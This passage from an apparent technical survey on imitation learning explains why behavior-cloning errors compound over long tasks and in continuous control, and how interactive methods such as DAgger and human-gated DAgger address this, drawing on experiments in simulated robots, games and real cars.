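To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues trained clones on tasks whose horizon they varied from 50 to 500 decisions. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks to the right by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. The experts were neural networks that were trained by reinforcement learning and chose actions deterministically. Each clone started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so the task was realizable. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged 1 at every horizon.

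For a given number of demonstrations, the gap in Walker2d was about the same at all horizons. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples. Because the gap is scaled, a flat curve means the unscaled loss grew in proportion to T, which the theorem allows when every decision earns reward. The Walker2d result goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because the proof counts any difference as a disagreement and so cannot explain why small differences in continuous joint forces did so little harm.

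The text experiment was less clear-cut. A small version of the language model GPT-2 had to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets, closing them all in the right order. It scored 1 for a valid sequence and 0 otherwise. The gap increased with the length of the completion when the number of demonstrations was fixed. A simple driving game with obstacles showed the same effect more weakly.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, since longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy and therefore a larger policy class. They estimated complexity from the size of the expert network's weights, which grew markedly with length for the brackets but much less for the driving game. This fits their explanation, but weight size is only a rough proxy for log|Π|. The experiment also shows that longer tasks often differ from shorter ones in more than length, even when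 the learner uses the same weights at every step.

Earlier benchmark results from Spencer and colleagues suggest the same. With 25 demonstrations, their clones scored 5,349 on Walker2d against the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, against 4,487. The largest shortfall was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clones averaged 3,353 and the expert 4,186, though both scores varied widely. They also repeated experiments in which others had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks.

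Spencer and colleagues explain these results by dividing imitation problems into three regimes. In the "easy" regime, the learner can represent the expert, so its error approaches zero with enough data and a broad policy class. In the "Goldilocks" regime, the learner cannot represent the expert, but the expert at least sometimes visits every state the learner will reach. In the "hard" regime, the learner cannot represent the expert and also reaches states the expert never visits. The benchmarks fell into the easy regime, as did the Walker2d and BeamRider tests of Foster and colleagues, where the expert and clone shared an architecture. Spencer and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which the expert and learner have different policy classes.

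### When the learner cannot copy the expert

Realizability often fails outside benchmarks, and theorists call this failure *misspecification*. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* gives the example of a human driver at an intersection who understands hand gestures that the car's software cannot recognize. Experts for legged robots often use information available only in simulation.

When the policy class is misspecified, minimizing log loss can select the wrong policy, and this is more likely in longer tasks. Suppose the learner can choose between two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly in 99.9% of runs, but in the rest it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of 1%. Policy B gives the expert's first action a probability of 10% in every run and copies the expert perfectly after that. A is better because it departs from the expert in about one run in a thousand,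 while B does so in nine out of ten.

B's average log loss is log(10) = 2.3 per run at any horizon. A's is 0.001 × T × log(100), which is 0.46 for 100 decisions and 4.6 for 1,000. Above 500 decisions, minimizing the log loss selects B, however much data there is. Minimizing the number of wrong actions also selects B, but only above about 900 decisions.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compared the clone with the best policy in the class, measuring each one's squared Hellinger distance from the expert over whole runs. Even with well-behaved policy classes, the clone's distance can be larger by a factor proportional to T. If a policy in the class gives zero probability to something the expert does, the factor can be infinite. For tasks with a total reward between 0 and 1, a factor of T in squared distance becomes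 a factor of √T in their bound on the lost reward.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid quadratic growth. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares two policies by the probabilities they assign to whole runs, and limits how much any one run can count. With that limit, A's rare bad runs in the example above could no longer outweigh its success in all the others. The estimator reduces the factor to a constant without further help from the expert, but the optimization is impractical for large networks.

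They also proved that methods that add up a separate loss for each time step cannot avoid a factor of order T in general. Their proof uses a problem in which the best policy's squared distance is only 2^−T. At T = 100, multiplying such a small error by 100 makes no practical difference, so it remains unclear how much this limit matters in real tasks. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they further showed that no efficient algorithm can nearly eliminate the factor, even for a simplified kind of language model.

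A better estimator cannot provide information about states missing from the demonstrations. According to Spencer and colleagues, growth of order T²ε is inevitable in the hard regime unless the learner can repeatedly consult the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a related result by Zhang and colleagues for cases where the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy. In these cases, the guarantee for any offline method must depend on how well the demonstrations cover the relevant states. Interactive training can avoid that dependence under an added condition on how the expert's preferences relate to the reward. Offline learning can also be difficult for reasons other than task length. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work that found an information bottleneck for offline learners even in tasks with a single decision.

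Copying the expert as closely as possible may also be the wrong goal. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* describes a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot reach that point. The robot would do better to learn a movement it can complete from start to finish. The paper proves that a learner that practices in the environment can avoid quadratic compounding even if no policy in its class matches the expert, provided the class contains good enough improvements at the states where it practices.

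### Imperfect demonstrations and rounded actions

Small flaws in the demonstrations can matter even if the learner's policy class contains the ideal policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. The learner must match how the expert would perform without the noise. Offline cloning then needs a number of demonstrations that grows roughly as (1 − η)^−T, where T is the number of decisions. With 5% noise, this factor is about 170 for 100 decisions and 28,500 for 200. If the learner knows how the noise behaves and can query the same noisy expert about the states it reaches, the number grows only as a power of T.

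Experiments tested this on sums of 31 numbers and on school-level math problems, using a noisy language model as the teacher. Training on the teacher's judgments of the student's own outputs clearly beat cloning when the noise was high and did about as well when it was low. Matching a better expert than the one in the recordings is a stricter goal than ordinary imitation, but a natural one when the demonstrator is skilled and makes occasional mistakes.

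Rounding is another source of error. Many systems round continuous actions, such as steering angles, to a fixed set of values to train with log loss. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves an upper bound on this method's error that grows quadratically with the horizon, and lower bounds that match it in general. The upper bound assumes that the controlled system is stable in a suitable sense. Stability alone does not rule out the exponential growth that *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves possible without rounding.

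## Why can errors grow exponentially in robots and other continuous systems?

The quadratic and linear bounds both depend on counting wrong actions. Counting works when the expert chooses from a short list, such as left or right, because a clone with enough data can pick exactly the same action, but the clone can only approximate a continuous action such as a steering angle.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, gives a simple example. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the expert's action is an unknown function of the state that never changes faster than the state does. A learner can get within about 1/n of this function from n noiseless examples, so the typical error with 1,000 examples is around 0.001. But no number of examples guarantees an exact match at states outside the examples. If any mismatch counts as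 an error, the expected error rate stays at 100% in the worst case. Log loss doesn't help, because its guarantee for a deterministic expert also requires the clone to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time.

With continuous actions, we have to measure errors by size and ask how a small error affects the rest of the run. Suppose changing one action by a distance d changes the total future cost by at most L·d when the clone stays in control afterward. The clone's extra cost is then at most L times the sum of its action errors on the expert's states over the run. L is similar to the recovery cost u, except that no expert takes over after the mistake. If deviations multiply while the clone is in control, L can grow exponentially with T.

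The quadratic bound for rounded actions in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* requires a stable system, and the probabilities of the rounded actions must also change only gradually with the state. Evenly spaced grids are more likely to satisfy the second condition than learned sets of actions, which can violate it even when their rounding error on the expert's data is small.

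### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

A system is stable if the effect of a small disturbance dies away. In open-loop control, the actions follow a fixed sequence regardless of the state, while in closed-loop control, a policy chooses each action based on the current state. A hanging pendulum with friction is open-loop stable because it comes to rest after a push with its motor off. A broom balanced upright on a palm is open-loop unstable, but a skilled person can make it closed-loop stable by moving their hand as it tilts.

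The theorems below use a strong version of this property, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Run the same system twice, with states x_t and x′_t and actions u_t and u′_t. The system has the property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for all such pairs of runs,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ Cρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖, summed over k = 1 to t

Apart from the constant C, the effect of any difference in the starting state or in an action shrinks to at most ρ times its size at each step. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an action error of 0.01 can shift the next state by at most 0.01, and ten steps later its effect is below 0.004. An error of 0.01 at every step never moves the state by more than 0.1. The closed-loop definition is the same, except that u_k and u′_k stand for disturbances added to the policy's own actions.

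If the clone's closed loop is stable, small errors stay small. Simchowitz and colleagues show that L is then at most C(2 + L_π)/(1 − ρ), where L_π is the maximum rate at which the clone's action changes with the state. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L_π = 1, the bound is 30 for a run of any length.

It is reasonable to assume that the system is stable under the expert's control, since a good driver corrects small deviations, but it may not be stable under the clone's. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that we can treat the clone's departures from the expert as disturbances to the expert's stable closed loop. Stability ensures that bounded disturbances have bounded effects, but a clone that destabilizes the system produces disturbances that grow exponentially.

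### A direction the expert never moves in

For a toy example, let x be a machine's sideways deviation, and suppose that

x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t

The expert always starts with x = 0 and applies no sideways action, so x and u are zero in every recording. A clone learns the rule u = 0.2x, which has zero error on both the training and held-out recordings.

Suppose a small mistake in some other direction knocks the machine sideways by 0.01. Without any action from the clone, the deviation would shrink to 0.9 times its size at each step. The clone adds 0.2 times the deviation, so the deviation instead grows to 1.1 times its size at each step.

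| Steps after the knock | Deviation if left alone | Deviation under the clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.026 |
| 25 | 0.0007 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 1.2 |

The clone's first wrong action is 0.002. Each later one is 10% larger than the one before because it responds to a deviation that the earlier actions increased. In the earlier steering example, a car with a fixed heading error drifted sideways at a constant speed. Here the speed of the drift is proportional to the distance already drifted, so the drift grows exponentially. In a real machine, this growth would end when the machine hit something or when the simple formula stopped being accurate.

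The example shows the mechanism, but it doesn't prove that exponential growth is unavoidable. Nothing in the data favored u = 0.2x over u = 0, and a learner that always chose zero where it had no data would be safe on this machine. A proof requires a case in which no choice is safe.

### Two machines with the same recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues build such a case from two machines that a learner cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates, x and y, and two controls, u and v. These are the formulas with the proof's adjustable parameter set to 1/4:

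| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.25x + 0.375y + u | −0.9375x + 0.375y + u |
| Next y | −0.375x + 0.5y + v | 0.5y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.25x − 0.375y | 0.9375x − 0.375y |
| Expert's v | 0.375x | 0 |

Both machines come to rest if left alone, and each expert keeps its own machine stable. In the relevant recordings, x is always zero, so both experts apply u = −0.375y and v = 0, and y halves at every step. The recordings from the two machines are therefore identical.

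A smooth clone that copies them must behave approximately like u = ax − 0.375y near the origin, and the data don't determine the slope a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.25 + a on machine 1 and by a − 0.9375 on machine 2. Deviations shrink on machine 1 only if a is between −2.25 and −0.25, and on machine 2 only if a is between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges don't overlap, and even with the best compromise, a ≈ −0.16, deviations grow by about 9% per step on both machines.

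Copying the expert can destabilize a machine that is stable by itself. On machine 1, x would grow by 25% per step if y didn't hold it back. A positive x pushes y down, and a negative y then pulls x back. The recorded action u = −0.375y cancels exactly this pull. The expert can safely cancel it because the expert also corrects x directly, but that correction never appears in the recordings.

Doing nothing would be safe on both machines, but it would fail to imitate the expert, who visibly acts whenever y is not zero.

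The proof also needs something to cause the first deviation. Half of the runs therefore start in a separate region where the expert's action follows an unknown curved function. The learner can approximate this function but not copy it exactly, and its error there throws the machine sideways in x. (A straight-line function wouldn't do, because a learner could recover it exactly from a few noiseless examples.)

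### The lower bounds

Let ε_n be the size of the error that remains on the expert's states after n demonstrations. It shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on how smooth and how high-dimensional the curved function is. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for every algorithm that returns a *simple* policy, some problem in their family leads to an extra cost of at least

c · min{1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

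Here c is a constant, L now limits how steeply the policy's average action changes with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope can change. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 decisions and about 17,000 for 200. The second term reflects the learner's other option, which is to avoid this growth by departing from the expert's demonstrated actions and accepting a fixed penalty.

A policy is simple if it chooses each action from the current state alone, its average action is smooth, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Ordinary neural networks trained on squared error fit this description if they are smooth enough. The bound holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, including reinforcement learning on them, and even if the learner knows the cost function. But it assumes the learner doesn't know the machine's dynamics. A learner that knew them could consider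 only policies that keep the machine stable.

Policies that aren't simple can avoid the exponential error in this construction. Consider the one-dimensional system x_{t+1} = ±ρx_t + u_t, where ρ is now greater than 1 and the learner doesn't know which sign is right. Any smooth fixed rule makes the deviation grow for one of the signs. But a policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx brings x to exactly zero within two steps, because one of the two is the right correction. Choosing between them by a coin toss at each step also works with high probability, as does inferring the sign from the last move. Action chunking, in which a policy commits to several actions at once, also falls outside the definition of a simple policy. For smooth policies whose randomness may vary with the state, the paper proves the weaker result that their error either grows exponentially or falls more slowly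 with additional data than their error on the expert's states.

If the system is unstable when left alone, like the broom, no choice of policy helps. A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the error proportional to 2^T · ε_n, up to a constant maximum, for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, even if its policy is random, jagged or dependent on the whole history. The expert's closed loop is still stable in these problems. The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, and 43 are enough for 100 decisions. Roughly speaking, a learner in one dimension can try both corrections in turn, but in many dimensions there are too many to try before the deviation becomes large.

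These are worst-case results, and they depend on the expert leaving some directions unexplored. The same paper proves that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are well spread, meaning that at each step after the first they fill a region in every direction with a smoothly varying density. The expert's closed loop must be stable and both policies smooth, but the system itself may be unstable. Once the clone's total error E on the expert's states is small enough, its extra cost is at most proportional to

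T · (E + √η) / (1 − ρ)²

where η is the chance that the expert is close to the edge of the well-covered region, or outside it. In the toy example, recordings with x slightly above and below zero would have exposed the wrong slope as a training error. A very steady expert doesn't provide such recordings, which is one reason for adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection.

### Falling loss, rising cost

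Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of machine 1 with a slightly milder instability. They trained networks on 8,192 recorded runs, then measured the largest deviation in the direction the expert never moves, over runs of up to 32 steps. As the plain clone trained, its loss on held-out recordings fell while this deviation rose.

Random actions scored better than all the learned policies. They caused larger deviations at first, but the stable machine damped them, whereas the clone's deviations accumulated. The score only counts sideways deviation, so it doesn't measure usefulness, and random actions don't accomplish anything. But the comparison does show that the deviations accumulated because of the learned feedback, not the machine.

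Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a similar gap between loss and performance in a standard benchmark. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, they cloned a Walker2d expert under very favorable conditions: 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic simulation and expert, and a network large enough to represent the expert. They trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples, so every update contains some noise. The held-out loss declined smoothly, but the reward in rollouts swung wildly, sometimes from one update to the next.

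More data didn't stop the swings, even when every update used freshly recorded runs. Block and colleagues tried 278 variations. Changing the network's size or architecture didn't help, and neither did standard regularization. Smaller steps and much larger batches did help, but they made training slower or required more computation. The most effective remedy was to keep a running average of the network's weights and use that average for the rollouts.

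They explain that, much as in the toy example, two networks can have almost the same loss while one damps deviations and the other amplifies them, and that training noise moves the policy back and forth between nearby networks of these two kinds. They proved that such a difference is possible in a simple linear system. If the clone's error grows with the deviation at a rate of at most δ, its squared loss is at most of order Tδ², while the lost reward can be of order T(e^{cTδ} − 1) for some constant c.

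These swings are compatible with the good Walker2d results of Spencer and colleagues and of Foster and colleagues. The swings died down toward the end of training, when the step size approached zero, so a finished policy can be good even if many earlier versions of it were not. They were also milder on some other tasks, including Humanoid, a simulated walker with many more joints. The practical danger is choosing a half-trained policy by its held-out loss.

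### How a robot's controller changes the growth

Most learned policies for robot arms don't set motor forces directly. They output a target position, and a fast proportional-derivative (PD) controller moves the joints toward it. Leaving aside compensation for gravity, the torque is

K_p · (target − position) − K_d · velocity

The stiffness K_p acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, and K_d acts like a damper. Zhang and colleagues note that such a controller makes the system stable if we treat the targets as the actions. For a position-controlled arm, the bound for stable systems is therefore more relevant than the harsher one for unstable systems.

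The two settings, called gains, also affect how much harm an imitation error does. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) cloned the same simulated motions under many combinations of gains. In all six tasks, clones succeeded more often with soft, strongly damped controllers, although these clones had higher held-out loss. Such controllers also succeeded more often when the researchers replayed fixed action sequences with random errors added. On a real Franka arm, they collected 100 demonstrations for each of four combinations of gains, and the soft, strongly damped combination gave the best policy.

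Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, provides a theory for this pattern. If the clone's target is off by ξ, the controller adds an unwanted torque of K_p·ξ, so a stiffer controller turns the same error into a stronger push. For a single joint with random target errors of intensity σ², the variance of the position error settles at

σ²K_p / (2K_d)

Halving the stiffness and doubling the damping reduces this variance to a quarter. For runs of limited length, Seo derives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound depends on the sum of the held-out loss and an allowance for imperfect generalization, multiplied by the controller's amplification. Ranking controllers by held-out loss alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

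Two experiments tested this. One simulated a single joint with the same random errors under every setting. In the other, neural networks learned to pick up and place a can, and a run counted as a failure if the joints strayed too far from the expert's path.

| Controller | Failures, single joint | Held-out loss, can task | Failures, can task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, strongly damped | 1% | 0.679 | 0% |
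| Stiff, strongly damped | 26% | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, weakly damped | 22% | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, weakly damped | 75% | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The clone with the lowest loss failed most often. Losses are not quite comparable across gains, because a softer controller needs a more distant target to produce the same force, so the clone must predict larger numbers. This is another reason not to choose gains by loss. The can experiment used only three training runs per setting, but the differences between the extreme settings are large.

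In this theory, the amplification stays bounded however long the run is, whereas the classical bound grows as T². The result relies on a linear approximation and on errors that are independent from one step to the next, so it leaves out the feedback in the toy example, where the clone's error depended on the deviation it had already caused. Softer gains reduce each error's effect on the arm, but they don't ensure that the clone steers back.

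### Measurements in simulated manipulation tasks

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how often robots damp small errors in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting a block, hanging up a tool and opening a drawer. At each chosen state, the simulator replayed a sequence of actions with a small error added to the first. The error was about the size of a trained policy's typical mistakes (for two of the tasks, this size was estimated using a policy from another task). Goyal then tracked the distance between the runs with and without the error and fitted a constant rate of growth or decay to it.

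A state counted as unstable if, at the fitted rate, the deviation would at least double over the measuring window, and as stable if it would at least halve. In both cases, the rate also had to be statistically distinguishable from zero. All other states went into a middle category. The table gives the share of demonstration states in each category for four of the tasks.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
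|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 0% | 21.1% | 0% | 69.7% |
| Hanging up a tool | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Preparing coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Opening a cabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

Depending on the task and the source of the states, 3% to 31% of states amplified the error over 24 steps, and at most 5.5% damped it. Most states did neither clearly. Over 8 steps, 40% to 85% amplified the error and less than 7% damped it.

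The window matters so much because the deviation usually grows quickly for a few steps and then levels off. A short window mostly captures the early rise, some of which may be the arm taking several steps to reach its slightly wrong target. The exponential lower bounds do not describe this leveling off. In the four tasks from the robomimic benchmark, the fitted growth at the median demonstration state was between about 24% and 87% over 24 steps. At the 9% per step of the two-machine example, a deviation would increase more than eightfold in that time.

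Some theoretical guarantees, including those of Zhang and colleagues, make the optimistic assumption that deviations shrink at a fixed rate throughout the task. Goyal's measurements don't support this assumption either, because the rate at which deviations grow varies widely between states of the same task and is rarely clearly negative.

In these tests, Goyal fixed the remaining actions in advance. For the ten tasks with a trained policy, Goyal also let the policy choose a new action at every step after the error. Only between 3 and 88 states per task were clearly stable under the policy's control, and almost none of the states that amplified an error under fixed actions damped it when the policy could react. Choosing new actions often stopped the clear growth but left the deviation in place.

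Each test added a single error, so the results don't show how errors add up over a whole run. They don't measure task success either, and an arm that stays a few millimeters off its original path may still pick up the block. Goyal attributes the lack of correction to the task-specific policies' training data, which consisted of expert demonstrations with no examples of recovery.

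## How does DAgger stop the growth, and what does it ask of the expert?

Ross and colleagues' DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm collects the examples of recovering from mistakes that are missing from an expert's recordings. The learner acts and makes its own mistakes, and the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions. If the expert can recover from mistakes quickly and the learner can fit the labels, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to T instead of T².

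### The algorithm, line by line

1. Start with an empty data set, D, and any policy π̂₁ from the learner's class.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy, π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each decision, it uses the expert's action with probability β_i and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy for T steps, once or several times.
4. Ask the expert which action it would take in every state that came up. The pairs (s, π*(s)) form the round's data set, D_i.
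5. Add D_i to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, to predict the expert's actions on all of D.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N rounds, then return the policy that did best in validation.

In step 4, the expert's answer goes into the data set but doesn't change the run. If the car is drifting to the right and the learner holds the wheel straight, the car keeps drifting. The data set gains images from closer and closer to the edge, each labeled "steer left".

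The mixing parameter β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary behavioral cloning. After that, it can shrink by a constant factor each round (1, 0.5, 0.25) or drop straight to 0. Ross and colleagues found that the immediate drop often works best. Keeping the expert partly in control can help if the first policies are so poor that they would fill the data set with states a better policy never reaches.

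Step 6 uses the data from all rounds because a policy trained only on the latest round might learn to recover from the edge of the lane but lose the ability to drive in the middle.

In the three-state problem, the cloned policy took the wrong turn in one run out of ten and got all 100 decisions in that run wrong, for an expected cost of 10. Suppose the policy makes 100 runs and the expert labels every state it visits. About ten of those runs end up in s2, so the expert labels that state nearly a thousand times with the action that leads out of it. Even if the retrained policy takes the wrong turn as often as before, it makes one wrong decision in each of those runs instead of 100, and the expected cost falls to 0.1.

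### Why some policy must do well on its own states

Retraining changes the policy, which changes the states it visits, so the new policy might fail somewhere the old one never went. Ross and colleagues dealt with this by treating the rounds as a problem in *online learning*. In online learning, the learner commits to a policy π̂_i in each round, then finds out its loss ℓ_i(π̂_i), and may switch to another policy for the next round. The loss function can change from round to round in any way at all. The learner's *regret* is the gap between its average loss and that of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight:

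(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min_{π∈Π} (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

A *no-regret* learner is one for which this gap is at most some γ_N that shrinks to zero as N grows.

To apply this to imitation, we set β to 0 for now and define ℓ_i(π) as the average disagreement between π and the expert on the states that π̂_i visited. Training on all the data so far then picks the policy that would have done best over all past rounds, a strategy called "follow the leader". This strategy has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl as the policy's parameters change. One more round of data can then move the lowest point only slightly, and γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N.

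Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy on all the states collected in N rounds. The no-regret property gives

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

Each term on the left is a policy's error on the states that the same policy visits, which is the error rate that the recovery-cost bound requires and that cloning doesn't control. The smallest of N numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one of the N policies has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. Substituting this into J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε gives

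J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + uTγ_N

After about uT rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, γ_N is around 1/(uT) and the last term is a constant:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

If the loss the learner minimizes is at least as large as the task's true cost in every state, the total cost is at most Tε_N + O(1), with no dependence on u. This bound also covers continuous steering if the cost we care about is the size of the steering error.

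When β is above zero, the expert makes some of the decisions, so the states visited differ somewhat from those the learner would reach alone. The expert stays out of an entire run with probability (1 − β_i)^T, which limits the difference between the two state distributions to 2Tβ_i. If β starts at 1 and halves every round, and a run has 600 decisions, the expert still makes at least one decision in 69% of runs in round 10, but in only 4% by round 15. The early rounds stop mattering in the long run as long as the average of the β_i goes to zero.

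The proof also assumes unlimited runs in every round. With only a few runs per round, the theorem requires a number of rounds proportional to u²T². For the one-minute drive with u = 20, that is 144 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. Ross and colleagues got good policies after 20 rounds in their experiments, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data DAgger needs. It is more useful for understanding how the error depends on T.

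### When the bound doesn't help

On the cliff, where u is about T, the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues concede that in this worst case training on the learner's own states may be no better than plain cloning.

The bound is also useless if no policy in the class fits the aggregated data. A linear controller, for example, might imitate the expert well near the center of the lane or near the edge, but not both. If the best compromise is wrong in 5% of the collected states and u is 20, the bound for 600 decisions is 20 × 600 × 0.05 = 600, the highest cost possible. The compromise may be worse than the cloned policy on ordinary road, because part of its limited capacity now goes to recoveries. More rounds don't help, since they only reduce γ_N.

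A third gap is that a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that requiring strong convexity, or some other way to achieve no regret, is a stronger assumption than earlier reductions made. For a large robot policy, the theorem therefore gives reason to expect DAgger to work but does not guarantee it. Foster and colleagues also proved that cloning with log loss has its own linear bound under realizability, so linear growth alone is no longer a reason to choose DAgger.

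### The first experiments

In the first test, a linear controller had to steer a kart in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off, and the game puts it back in the middle of the track when it does. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 examples.

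More laps by the human expert didn't reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. Policies trained with SMILe, an earlier interactive method, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policies almost never fell after five rounds and didn't fall at all after 15. All the methods used the same kind of simple controller, so the difference came from the training states and from how each method combined the results of its training rounds.

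The second test was a version of Super Mario Bros. in which the learner set four buttons (left, right, jump and speed) five times a second. The expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so labeling required only computing time. Here too, the cloned policy stopped improving as expert data accumulated. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the recordings never included the view from right next to one. With DAgger, the expert labeled the situations where earlier policies got stuck, and later policies learned from those labels to jump free.

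Ross and colleagues also used this game to compare choices of β. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger went slightly farther on average when β halved each round (3,030 units) than when it dropped to zero after the first (2,980). They suspect that the second version wasted data on long stretches of Mario standing in one place, whereas in the first an occasional action by the expert got him moving again. Shrinking β by only a tenth per round slowed learning considerably, and performance was still rising at the end of the 20 rounds.

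In a third experiment, on reading handwritten words, errors could compound much less. The program identified letters from left to right and used its previous answer as an input for the next. A program that read each letter independently got 82% of them right. Training with the correct previous letter as input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own previous guesses, reached 85.5%. The modest gain is unsurprising because a wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input and leaves the image of the next letter intact.

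### Forward training, SMILe and AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways to train on the learner's own states. *Forward training* builds a separate policy for each time step, in order. The policy for step 5 trains on the states that the policies for steps 1 to 4 lead to, so the distribution of states in training exactly matches the one in use, and the uTε bound applies. But a one-minute drive would need 600 policies, and the learner couldn't complete the drive until all of them were trained.

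*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts with the expert in full control and gradually hands control to learned policies. Each round trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture of policies reaches, then gives it a small share of the expert's decisions. With the setting used in the kart game, the expert's share falls by a tenth each round, to 12% after 20 rounds, and the final policy divides that 12% among the learned policies. It picks one of them at random for every decision, including the early, poor ones, whereas DAgger returns a single policy. Ross and colleagues attribute some of the kart's remaining falls to SMILe's random choice.

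DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally, however serious their consequences. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) later introduced AggreVaTe, which runs the learner up to a random step, tries one action there, lets the expert finish the run and records the total cost from that point on. It then trains the next policy to choose actions from which the expert can finish at low cost. This replaces the worst-case u with the actual cost of individual mistakes, but it requires an observable cost, and each run by the expert yields an estimate for only one action.

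### What people find hard about labeling

In Mario, the expert was a program that could label any state instantly and consistently. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) explains why this is harder for a human expert in a real car.

The first problem is safety. DAgger has to let a partly trained policy drive, because it collects training data from the states that policy reaches. Starting from a cloned policy reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

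The labels also get worse, because people steer by watching how the car responds and adjusting. When β is 0, the car never responds to the expert's steering, so the expert gets no feedback. When β is between 0 and 1, control switches between the expert and the learner, and the car seems to react late. Drivers adapt, often by overcorrecting. Kelly and colleagues compare this to the oscillations that pilots can cause by repeatedly correcting to steady an aircraft.

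Memory also makes labeling harder. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* points out that human demonstrators inevitably draw on earlier observations and on preferences that no sensor records. Someone who decided two seconds ago to pass an obstacle on the left will steer to the left of it. A person labeling a state that the learner drove into has made no such decision, and may choose a different side from one run to the next.

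Finally, the expert must label every state in every round of DAgger. In the kart game, the expert had to supply about 15,000 joystick positions over 15 rounds for one track.

### Letting a person take over

Kelly and colleagues address this with HG-DAgger, or "human-gated" DAgger. The learner drives until the human supervisor judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The supervisor then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The data set contains only the original demonstrations and the supervisor's actions during these recoveries. Because the supervisor always has either full control or none, the labels should be about as good as those from ordinary driving.

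Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 meters, first in simulation and then with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. All methods started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 examples, and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the first 5,000 decisions on the test vehicle, the policy trained only by cloning left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger policy stayed on the road and had no collisions. These counts are far too small to rank the two interactive methods, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

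In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls caused the instability. Their version of DAgger may have made this needlessly worse. They started β at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after each round, which leaves it at 0.44 in the fifth, so control would have switched between the expert and the learner at about every second decision.

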